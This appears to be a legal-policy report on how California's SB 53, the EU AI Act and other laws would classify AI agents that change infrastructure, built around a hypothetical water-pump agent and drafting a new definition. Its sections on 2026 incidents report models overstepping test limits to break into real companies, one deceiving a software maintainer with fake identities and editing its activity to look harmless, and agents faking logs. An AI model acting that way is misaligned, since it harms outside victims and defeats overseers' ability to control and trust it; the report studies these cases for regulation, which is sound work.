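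That is 3% of the $1 billion property threshold, which the failure would reach only if it destroyed an average of $25,000 in property for each of the 40,000 people. Trade lost by shops and restaurants that had to close might not count, because SB 53 refers to damage to or loss of "property". Since there were no injuries either, the event falls outside three of the four incident definitions whatever the agent did. The fourth covers deception, and in Versions A and B the agent did not deceive its developer.

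If the burst main also injures 12 people in the street, the number no longer matters, because a loss of control that injures one person is enough. The dispute would then be over whether there was a "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define.

In Version A, the managers put the agent in charge of the pumps and it chose badly. If an engineer could have switched it off at any time, that looks like an ordinary malfunction. Version B is harder to classify. The company could say that nobody controlled the agent because nobody knew it was changing pump settings. The provider could answer that the agent stayed within its permissions and would have stopped if told to. The wording slightly favours the company, because people can lose control of an agent that isn't trying to escape, whereas "evading" control, the term used in the definition of catastrophic risk, suggests some effort to do so.

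In Version C, the developer would, oddly, have to report an accident but not a deliberate attack. If the outsider lost control of the agent, the injuries make the event reportable. If the outsider ordered the attack and the agent did as instructed, nobody lost control of it, and 12 injuries are far too few for the catastrophic category.

The 60 serious injuries pass the harm threshold, but the definition of "catastrophic risk" also requires the model to have done one of the listed things. In Version A it did none of them, because it had permission to run the pumps and did not break into anything or evade anyone. A plain mistake by an authorised agent therefore falls outside the definition, however many victims there are.

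| Result of the burst main | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless the agent deceived its developer |
| 12 people injured | Probably not reportable | Arguable | Reportable if the outsider had lost control of the agent |
| 60 people seriously injured | Probably not reportable | Arguable | Reportable if nobody was meaningfully supervising the agent, or if the outsider had lost control of it |

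The words "single incident" could matter too. If one agent broke into 30 small waterworks in a night and two people were seriously injured at each, the total would also be 60. SB 53 does not settle whether that is one incident, as a regulator would argue, or 30 incidents with two victims each, as a developer might.

Even when an event is reportable, the developer's deadline starts only on the day it discovers the event, and SB 53 does not require the water company to tell the developer. The company could file its own report through the state's reporting system, which is open to the public, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review reports only if they come from developers.

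### What the developer owes before an accident

Most of SB 53 applies whether or not anything goes wrong. By the time it releases a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a report stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. In Version A, the managers could check that report before connecting the agent to the pumps.

A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law therefore addresses capability, but the company sets the thresholds. The Assembly committee calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it prescribes no particular standards for these documents.

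The company must follow the framework it has written. If the framework promises to test every model for its ability to break into computers, and the company skips the test for one model, it has broken the law even if the model never harms anyone. The penalty is up to $1 million. This duty helps somewhat with Version C but much less with Version B, because a framework about catastrophes can leave out a tendency to overstep instructions if the most likely result is one burst main. Smaller frontier developers owe the basic report and incident reports, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

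SB 53 also leaves in place other laws that do not depend on any computing threshold. On 15 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Three days earlier, four nonprofit organisations drew up a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, but the nonprofits are seeking a court order under a general statute on business practices.

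### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are separate from its high-risk category, so they apply to a model inside an office agent even if the agent is not high-risk. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Computing power only creates a presumption that a model meets this test, starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider whose model reaches that threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

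The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, computing power, and reach among businesses and other users. The Commission may also consider tests of what the model can do, its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. A small model that works well as an agent could therefore be subject to duties in the EU even if it falls below California's threshold.

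Annex XIII deals with the model and the tools that come with it, so it does not solve the problem in Version B. The agent could change pump settings through one customer's account, which the Commission would have no reason to know about when it assessed the model.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Recital 110 in the Act's preamble mentions tool use as a source of systemic risk, and gives the ability to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure as an example. A burst main in one town is too local to be a systemic risk, but a model's tendency to use any login it finds would affect all the provider's customers. The Act requires the provider to look for such risks if they are large enough, whereas the directives that bind water companies do not.

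The incident rule is also broader than the American ones. A "serious incident" includes serious harm to one person's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, even if nobody lost control of the system. If the burst main seriously injured one of the 12 people in the street, the provider would have to report it in Versions A and B, provided it learned of the accident. If nobody was injured, it is less certain that the provider would have to report. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible, and the water came back after two days. An authority would therefore have to rely on serious damage to property.

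### The case for counting computing power

The best argument for a computing threshold is that a company can apply it before training starts. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second. Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 58 days on 20,000 chips. A run of that size has to be planned, so the company knows in advance that it will cross the American threshold, and the European one within the first week.

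This argument appears in SB 53's instructions for future revisions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering whether a developer can tell in advance if it is covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power does well on all three, at least compared with a test of hacking skill, which evaluators can run only once a model exists. Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run from a company's chips and their electricity use, though they depend on the company for the exact figure.

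A high threshold also spares small firms. Companies that can afford a training run above it can probably also afford evaluators and lawyers, and the revenue test reduces the requirements for those that can't.

### The case against it

Critics of computing-power thresholds argue that computing power is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger. California's legislators partly conceded this in the findings of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

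Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it was written for. Distillation has a similar effect, because the smaller model learns from the larger one's answers and its developer need not repeat all the original training. The first version of New York's law addressed distillation directly, but the legislature removed that provision. A fixed threshold can also cover too much, as the 1990s export controls on supercomputers did once ordinary machines became fast enough to exceed the limit. If chips keep getting cheaper, training runs of 10^26 operations will become ordinary.

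Agents add a further difficulty because much of their capability comes from outside the model. In Liu's programming example, an older model run in a loop outperformed its successor with no extra training. Neither state counts the computing power a customer uses to run a model, so an agent that runs all night or as a thousand copies has the same legal status as one that answers a single question.

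In Version C, an outsider who wants to attack a waterworks can download a freely available model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and add hacking tools to it. If the model's developer has no model above that threshold, it has no duties under SB 53, however well the agent performs. If it does have one, SB 53 encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving its smaller models.

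These objections are strong against using computing power to measure danger, but weaker against using it to choose which companies must start testing. A law can use a computing threshold to select companies and then regulate them according to their test results, which is roughly how the EU rules work. This makes the law less predictable, however. The threshold was supposed to let developers work out their legal position from their computing budget, but a small developer cannot do that if the Commission may designate its model because of the model's autonomy.

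How quickly a threshold can be corrected matters as much as where it starts. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself. An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can only advise, and the Legislature has to pass a new law to make a change. New York's regulator has broad power to make rules under the state's act, but it probably could not change a number fixed in the statute.

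### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

No federal statute had overridden either state law by early December 2026, although members of Congress had proposed doing so several times. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a new federal act could end its duties without California amending the law.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as covering state laws "targeting the development of AI models". The suspension would most obviously apply to laws that define their scope by the model. Montana's duty on whoever uses AI to control a pump station would probably survive, since it does not concern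 development.

Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that rise with the size of the developer, including the independent audits that both states dropped. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. As late as 19 November, another bipartisan group had published only an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

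President Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT warns that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets. But an executive order does not repeal a state statute. In March, Cooley advised developers to keep complying with both laws until Congress or the courts act.

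## Agents that entered outside systems in 2026, and which definitions would have applied

In Version C, an outsider's agent enters the water company's systems from the internet. Agents entered the systems of real organisations in 2026, and in most confirmed cases the outsider was an AI developer testing its own model.

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. Its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The models took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

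### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three intrusions on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 9 September it added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Each assignment was a "capture the flag" exercise, built by the security firm Irregular, in which the model had to break into a machine at an invented company and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the test machines online. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards against hacking that it includes in its products.

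| Model | What it reached | What it did as signs of a real target appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the invented one, where it took user data and deleted records | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, then a security company's database | Continued, while writing that it was in a simulation |
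| An internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Several outside organisations | Tried and failed to end the task before it broke in |

In July, Anthropic called these events closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. In September it revised that judgement, finding that the models had shown "biased reasoning" (a tendency to explain away evidence that a target was real) and "recklessness" (a willingness to do harm to finish a task).

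Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence that the target was real was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance in the original run, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

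In these incidents, the agents treated whatever they could reach as part of the job, as the agent does in Version B. They did not defy a written limit, because none of the instructions listed which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is to investigate all four incidents.

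### The same testing firm at Google and Meta

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during one of Irregular's exercises, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). An invented company again shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google contacted the companies and confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after a newspaper reported them. Google had not thought public disclosure was required, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

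Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* relays a report that the model changed that company's internal systems. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta promised a full account after its investigation, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

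All these cases involve one testing firm, so they are weak evidence about how often such accidents happen. They are better evidence about how the models behave, because the faulty set-up explains why the agents could reach real companies but not why models from three developers went ahead and entered their systems.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

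Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs were not independent, though, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on a public site.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

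AISI treats the episode as a serious incident and accepts that its own choices contributed. A mistake in the instructions sometimes made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. No one had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI's October paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the software project. Anthropic said in September that it planned to assess the records itself.

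### An attacker at a Mexican water utility

Nobody had asked for any of these intrusions. At a California hearing on 10 August, a state homeland security official told legislators that "there was no attacker" in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) instead covers people who try to use Claude for malicious activity.

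The share of the work an agent does alone cannot distinguish the two. An Anthropic manager told the same hearing that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on 30 organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The spying was highly automated, but people had chosen the victims and wanted the result.

The best-documented case at an infrastructure operator also began as misuse. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a security firm that specialises in industrial systems, describes how an unknown attacker entered the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026. The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data collected.

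The attacker had told Claude to survey the office network. Claude picked out a server connected to the industrial side as a valuable target and tried to get into it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

According to Dragos, the attacker had not previously aimed to reach industrial equipment. So a person ordered the break-in, but the model singled out the route towards the controls. A law limited to conduct "nobody requested" would have to specify whether that phrase applied to the whole intrusion or to each step.

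Dragos warns against reading too much into the case. It had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and the models brought no new industrial techniques, though they reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed. In August, Gleason, who leads infrastructure security work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the California hearing that recent attacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states had compromised control networks. Gleason also mentioned an industry report on attackers who used advanced AI models against such networks, but did not establish that it concerned the Minnesota attacks.

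None of the accounts of unrequested intrusions identifies the victim as a water, energy or transport operator. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes harm to critical infrastructure as something a future model could cause, and calls for federal testing standards and disclosure duties before such harm occurs.

### Two events under the definitions

The table covers one event of each kind: the package that Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's test and the intrusion at the Mexican utility. It applies each law as though it had been in force where the event happened.

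| Definition | Mythos 5's package | Mexican water utility |
|---|---|---|
| "AI system" in the EU AI Act | Met, but no duty follows from that alone | Met, but no duty follows from that alone |
| The Act's high-risk class for infrastructure | Not met, because the agent was no part of the systems it entered | Not met, for the same reason |
| Organisations covered by NIS2 | Depends on the security company's services and size. If covered, it must report a significant incident | Very probably met. The utility must secure its systems and report a significant incident |
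| "Critical safety incident" in SB 53 | Probably not met, because nobody was hurt. Anthropic need not report | Not met, because nobody was hurt. Neither AI company need report |
| Unauthorised access under US computer-crime law | Doubtful, because no person intended the access | Met by the attacker, who faces prosecution |

The duties in the NIS2 row fall on the organisations that the agents entered. Under these definitions, the model's developer would not have had to report either event, although Anthropic could see from the records of its own test what the agent had done.

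California has already reached a similar result in the OpenAI case. Its Office of Emergency Services concluded that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold, and a spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The state learned of the summer's incidents because the companies disclosed them voluntarily.

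The office may have conceded too much. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which might have met SB 53's deception category, the only one that requires no injury. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, but the company could dispute that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

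### Where computer-crime law applies

Computer-crime law covers a break-in whatever tool the intruder uses. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information. The attacker in the Mexican case would easily fit that description. The statute is much harder to apply to a developer whose model unexpectedly left its test environment, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

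Cohen and colleagues, who are lawyers, suggest that a clause on recklessly causing damage might apply. They argue that a company acts recklessly if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model some connection to the outside world. But the clause applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the access itself still has to be intentional.

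They also cite the 1991 decision that upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Morris did not direct each copy, which helps their argument. But Morris meant his program to spread to other people's machines, whereas Anthropic believed its test had no connection to the internet.

Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the country's computer-misuse statute dates from 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm online should be an offence. The firm thinks the conduct at Hugging Face would probably have broken American law if a person had done it.

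An American appeals court is considering the related question of whether a customer's consent is enough to let an AI agent use a website when the site's owner refuses. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) describes the dispute, in which Amazon objects to an agent that shops on its site for customers. In Version B, the water company owns the system and supplied the account, so even a ruling for Amazon would not make the agent's pump change a clear case of hacking.

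A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting, under existing offences, anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This includes people who employ AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for criminal purposes. The order cannot remove the need to prove intent, so it does little about an agent that enters a system without anyone directing it to.

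### Ordinary liability

A company can also sue if an agent breaks into its systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims only for violations of the statute, so the problem of intent arises again. A negligence claim does not require intent, but according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, claimants would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm.

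Foreseeability is easier to prove after the summer of 2026. A developer sued over the January incident could argue that nobody expected a model to leave a test and attack a real company, but a developer that runs a similar test today without checking whether its machines are online could hardly make that argument. In California, AB 316 also prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer and the firm that set up the test might still share responsibility, since Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access.

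In Version B, foreseeability would depend on whether the provider or the water company should have expected an office agent to use an engineer's account on the pumps.

A negligence claim depends on the victim learning what happened. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organisations it described, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

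## What a definition tied to behaviour or capability would have to contain

The 7 July 2025 version of California's SB 833 would have covered the agent in Version B at a state-run waterworks, but perhaps also an agent that could edit only the staff rota. A workable definition would cover the agent with access to the pumps but not the one with access only to the rota.

### Requirements for a legal definition

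Schuett sets six requirements for a legal definition. It must not cover too much, which in the EU follows from the principle of proportionality, or so little that the law fails in its purpose. It must be precise and understandable. In 1926 the US Supreme Court held that a statute violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". As a matter of good drafting, people should also be able to apply the definition with little effort, using information they normally have, and it should still work as technology advances.

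For an agent, only the customer can apply a test that depends on accounts, and only the provider can apply one that depends on how the model tends to behave. A law that uses both tests has to assign each to the company that can apply it.

Adding a second capability would not exclude Schuett's vending machine, because another of his sample capabilities, making decisions "by technological means without human involvement", arguably covers it too. The machine differs from a pump controller in how much depends on it, so the definition also needs an element about the service the equipment supports.

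### The "electronic agent" of 1999

American law has long defined one kind of agent by how people use it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic records or performances, "without review or action by an individual". The definition names no sector or particular technology. One of the commissioners' examples is an online bookshop whose computer takes and confirms an order. The act is a model for state legislatures, and 49 of the 50 states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Michigan's legislature copied the definition word for word.

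Congress used nearly the same definition in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. The version in the U.S. Code adds that the review or action must be missing "at the time of the action or response". Somebody reviews almost every program at some point, if only when installing it, and without those words a company could claim that this review was enough. The water company might similarly claim that an engineer who approved the agent's general plan in January had reviewed every pump change since.

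The commissioners treated an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Stanford Law School's research project *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* starts from the hypothesis that these statutes can already handle many of the problems AI agents raise in transactions.

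As written, the statutes would not help much with pumps, because the model act applies to transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and raising the pressure in a water main is not a transaction. Its definition is also broad enough that a float switch arguably meets it. That breadth does little harm in a law that mainly makes a machine's orders binding on its user, but a law requiring testing and record-keeping would need a narrower definition.

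The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July, would place duties on providers of agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and their agents would have to follow users' instructions and keep auditable records. Under the bill, agents are expected to enter a platform through a separate "door", with access that the platform can revoke, instead of acting as the user. In Version B, the agent worked through an engineer's account, so the control system had no separate agent access to revoke. The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

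### Scales of autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* reports that researchers grade autonomy by how much of a task the agent performs, by the agent's role relative to the user, or by the user's role relative to the agent.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels used for automated driving into a scale of autonomy, which runs from a system that acts only as a person dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. It adds a separate scale for an agent's effect on its environment, from "observation only" to nearly full control. An agent that reads pressure gauges all night unsupervised ranks high for autonomy but lowest for effect.

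They suggest that "empowerment", a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how far an agent's actions can change what it later senses, could measure this effect. The measure suits a robot in a room better than an agent in a waterworks, which could burst a water main and still score low if it received no readings from that pipe.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on what the user does. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the pumps.

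| Level | User's role | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An engineer plans the day, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The engineer and the agent share the work, and the engineer can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the schedule, and asks the engineer for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or reaches a change that needs permission |
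| 5 | Observer | The engineer can read the log and press an emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for organisations that build their own agents, adopts their five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning an autonomy level would cause problems in a statute. An evaluator sets a pass mark and lets the agent work alone. If the agent fails, a person gives it a little more help in each round until it passes, and the amount of help determines the level.

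Suppose an agent must keep the pressure within limits on 95% of simulated days to pass. It does so on 80% of days alone and on 96% when an engineer approves its changes, so the test puts it at level 4. The company could still run it alone and accept the worse result. The test gives an agent a lower autonomy score if it performs badly without supervision, and a law that used the score would regulate that agent more lightly. The company's actual settings are a better guide to whether anyone checks the agent's changes.

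### What usage data can add

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, the individual steps in which a model uses a tool, from customers who build on the company's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls and tended to label them as involving a person when none was involved, so 73% is an upper limit.

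The study also found that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, and that testing before release cannot fully reveal it.

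An average approval rate can also be high when people approve few of the actions that matter. Suppose the example agent takes 400 actions in a day. Of these, 12 change a physical setting, such as a pump's pressure, and an engineer approves 3 of the 12 beforehand. The other 388 are searches, emails and reports, and staff approve 297 of them. The company can truthfully report that people approved 300 of the 400 actions, or 75%, even though 9 of the 12 physical changes went ahead without approval.

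Percentages of all actions are also easy to manipulate. The 9 unapproved changes make up 2.25% of the day's actions. If the agent looked up another 400 records, that share would fall to about 1.1%, but the pumps would be in just as much danger. A regulator would learn more from the number of unapproved changes and the size of each one.

### A draft and the reasons for each part

The following draft puts these elements together.

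- A covered agent is an AI system, together with its tools and accounts, that can change the state of an essential service, directly or through other software, in a way that could interrupt the service or make it unsafe.
- It can make such a change without a person approving that particular change beforehand.
- It holds the access it needs to do so, whether or not anyone planned this.
- The infrastructure operator must reassess an agent before connecting a new tool or account to it, and when the provider replaces its model.
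- A system is not a covered agent if people have fixed in advance how it responds to every input.

**The power to change a service.** *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agents' tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on something outside the agent. The draft covers only agents that can act. "Essential service" can take its meaning from the EU's critical entities directive, which includes drinking water. "Through other software" stops a company from avoiding the law by having its agent write a script that runs the pumps. The phrase doesn't cover an agent that edits the rota, because its mistakes affect the pumps only through what people do. It also doesn't cover an agent that talks an engineer into opening the wrong valve, which is a gap in the definition.

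The words "could interrupt the service or make it unsafe" give operators a reason to set hard limits on what an agent can do. An agent that can only adjust pumps may fall outside the definition if the control system rejects any pressure above a safe maximum and prevents the agent from stopping the last working pump. The operator would need an engineer's assessment to show this.

**No approval beforehand.** This element adapts the E-SIGN wording to single changes. It attaches duties to unattended agents but does not ban them. Anthropic argues against laws that require a person to approve every action, because they may add friction without improving safety. It sells agents, so it has an interest in the answer, but its data show experienced users moving from approving each step to watching and interrupting. Nearly all of that evidence comes from programming, where people can test the work before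 releasing it, whereas a change to a pump takes effect at once.

The approval step should also be outside the agent's control. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and digital regulator, IMDA, recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may "forget" an instruction to ask for it.

The definition would have to cover an agent's access to infrastructure, whether or not that access was planned. Suppose the agent in Version B works for four months before it operates a pump. At 400 actions a day, it would log about 48,000 actions and no physical change. A definition based on past behaviour would exclude the agent until the day of the accident, while one based on access would include it from the day the administrator connected the account.

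"Holds" is narrower than "could obtain". An agent might find a password in an old ticket, but an operator can't search every file for passwords before each assessment. If the agent uses a password it has found, under the draft this counts as connecting a new account, so the operator must stop the agent and reassess it as soon as the log shows the use.

**Reassessment.** Feng and colleagues propose certificates that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings changed, with a quicker renewal for minor updates. The draft gives a similar reassessment duty to the infrastructure operator, which knows about new connections first. For most office tools, the operator would only have to ask whether the account can change anything the water supply depends on. In Version B, the administrator would have had to ask this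 before connecting the engineer's account.

IMDA's rule of thumb that people should not give an agent more rights than they have themselves would not have been enough. The engineer was entitled to change the pumps, so giving the agent the same right would have followed the rule. IMDA also advises granting only the access a task needs, which would have removed the agent's access to the pumps.

Several companies can be involved in one agent at different stages, and the draft assigns each duty to the company that can carry it out.

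| Stage | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Provider | Test whether the agent exceeds its instructions or permissions, publish the results, and let customers limit its access |
| Connection | Infrastructure operator | List what each account can change and remove what the work does not need |
| Use | Infrastructure operator | Record every change, and keep a way to stop the agent and run the equipment without it |
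| Accident | Infrastructure operator, and the deployer if that is someone else | Tell the authorities and the provider |
| Afterwards | Provider | Check whether other customers face the same fault, and correct it |

The provider doesn't know its customers' accounts, so its duties can't depend on whether a particular agent is covered. They have to apply to every agent that can act through accounts a customer supplies, including one that only books meeting rooms, which means they have to be light.

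**Simple automation.** The last part of the definition follows the EU AI Act in excluding systems that only apply rules people have written. An engineer can read those rules and predict what the system will do, and the operator's general duties already cover it. The exclusion does not mean such systems are safe, since a badly written rule can also burst a water main.

### The draft applied to Versions A, B and C

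In Version A, the definition covers the agent as soon as the managers give it control of the pumps, whether they tell it to protect the mains or to save electricity. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, coverage depends on which of those goals they give it. Version A also requires the company to list what the agent can change and keep a way to run the pumps without it.

In Version B, the duties begin when the administrator connects the account. A company that never asks what the account can do will break the law without knowing it, and the main may still burst. But an inspector could find the violation months earlier from a list of the agent's accounts, without having to prove intent.

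The draft is limited in Version C because the outsider's agent has no access until it breaks in, so the definition covers it only when the damage is about to start. The outsider is also the deployer, and a criminal is unlikely to report an accident. The draft helps more when the outsider is an AI company testing its own model, as in most of the intrusions confirmed in 2026, because the company can be required to report what its agent did. But the draft would not have applied to those intrusions, since none is known to have reached a water, energy or transport operator. Preventing Version C requires testing whether a model can break into systems, and a definition based on access cannot provide that.

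### Hard cases

| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No | People fixed its response |
| AI that adjusts 100,000 home thermostats | Probably | It could disturb the power grid |
| Script that starts a pump at 2 a.m. | No | People fixed its response |
| AI agent that writes and installs such a script | Yes | It changes the service through other software |
| Antivirus program that blocks files on a fixed list | No | People fixed its response |
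| Antivirus program that judges unknown files by itself | Yes, on control computers | It could shut down the control program |
| Industrial controller with fixed logic | No | People fixed its response |
| Industrial controller that uses a trained model | Yes, unless hard limits keep it safe | It chooses settings that nobody specified |

Each thermostat affects only one home, but a company that switches on 100,000 of them together, each controlling a 2-kilowatt heater, adds 200 megawatts of demand. Under the draft, the connection duties fall on the infrastructure operator, here the grid company, which never gave the thermostat company access to anything. To cover this case, a legislature would have to treat the thermostat company as an operator too.

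Antivirus software is a harder case. It acts without approval because a delay could let an attack spread, and it often has extensive rights. If it mistakes a pump control program for an attack and blocks the program, the pumps may stop. Montana's law excludes cybersecurity tools, and the EU excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity from its infrastructure category. Exempting a product that can only block files would be reasonable, but exempting a general-purpose agent used for security would be risky because the agent might have wider access than anything else on the network. It would be better to cover both and let operators meet their duties for the simple product with a short assessment and a tested way to restore blocked files.

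Some controllers have fixed logic but adjust their own settings, for example by responding more gently when a valve sticks. Under a strict reading, the exclusion covers them, because people also wrote the formula for the adjustment. But a controller with a trained model also follows a formula, so "fixed in advance" has to mean that an engineer could work out the response from the rules. Borderline products would lead to disputes, as they do under the AI Act.

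### Objections

Critics could say the draft covers too much. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated from downloads that tools for taking action grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads do not show whether anyone ran the tools, but agents' ability to change things is no longer unusual. A water company can take most office agents outside the definition by giving them read-only accounts. A hospital often can't, because an agent that updates medication records needs to write to them, and a wrong entry could make care unsafe. A legislature could narrow the definition by beginning with equipment for water and energy, but it would lose the advantage of a definition that names no sector.

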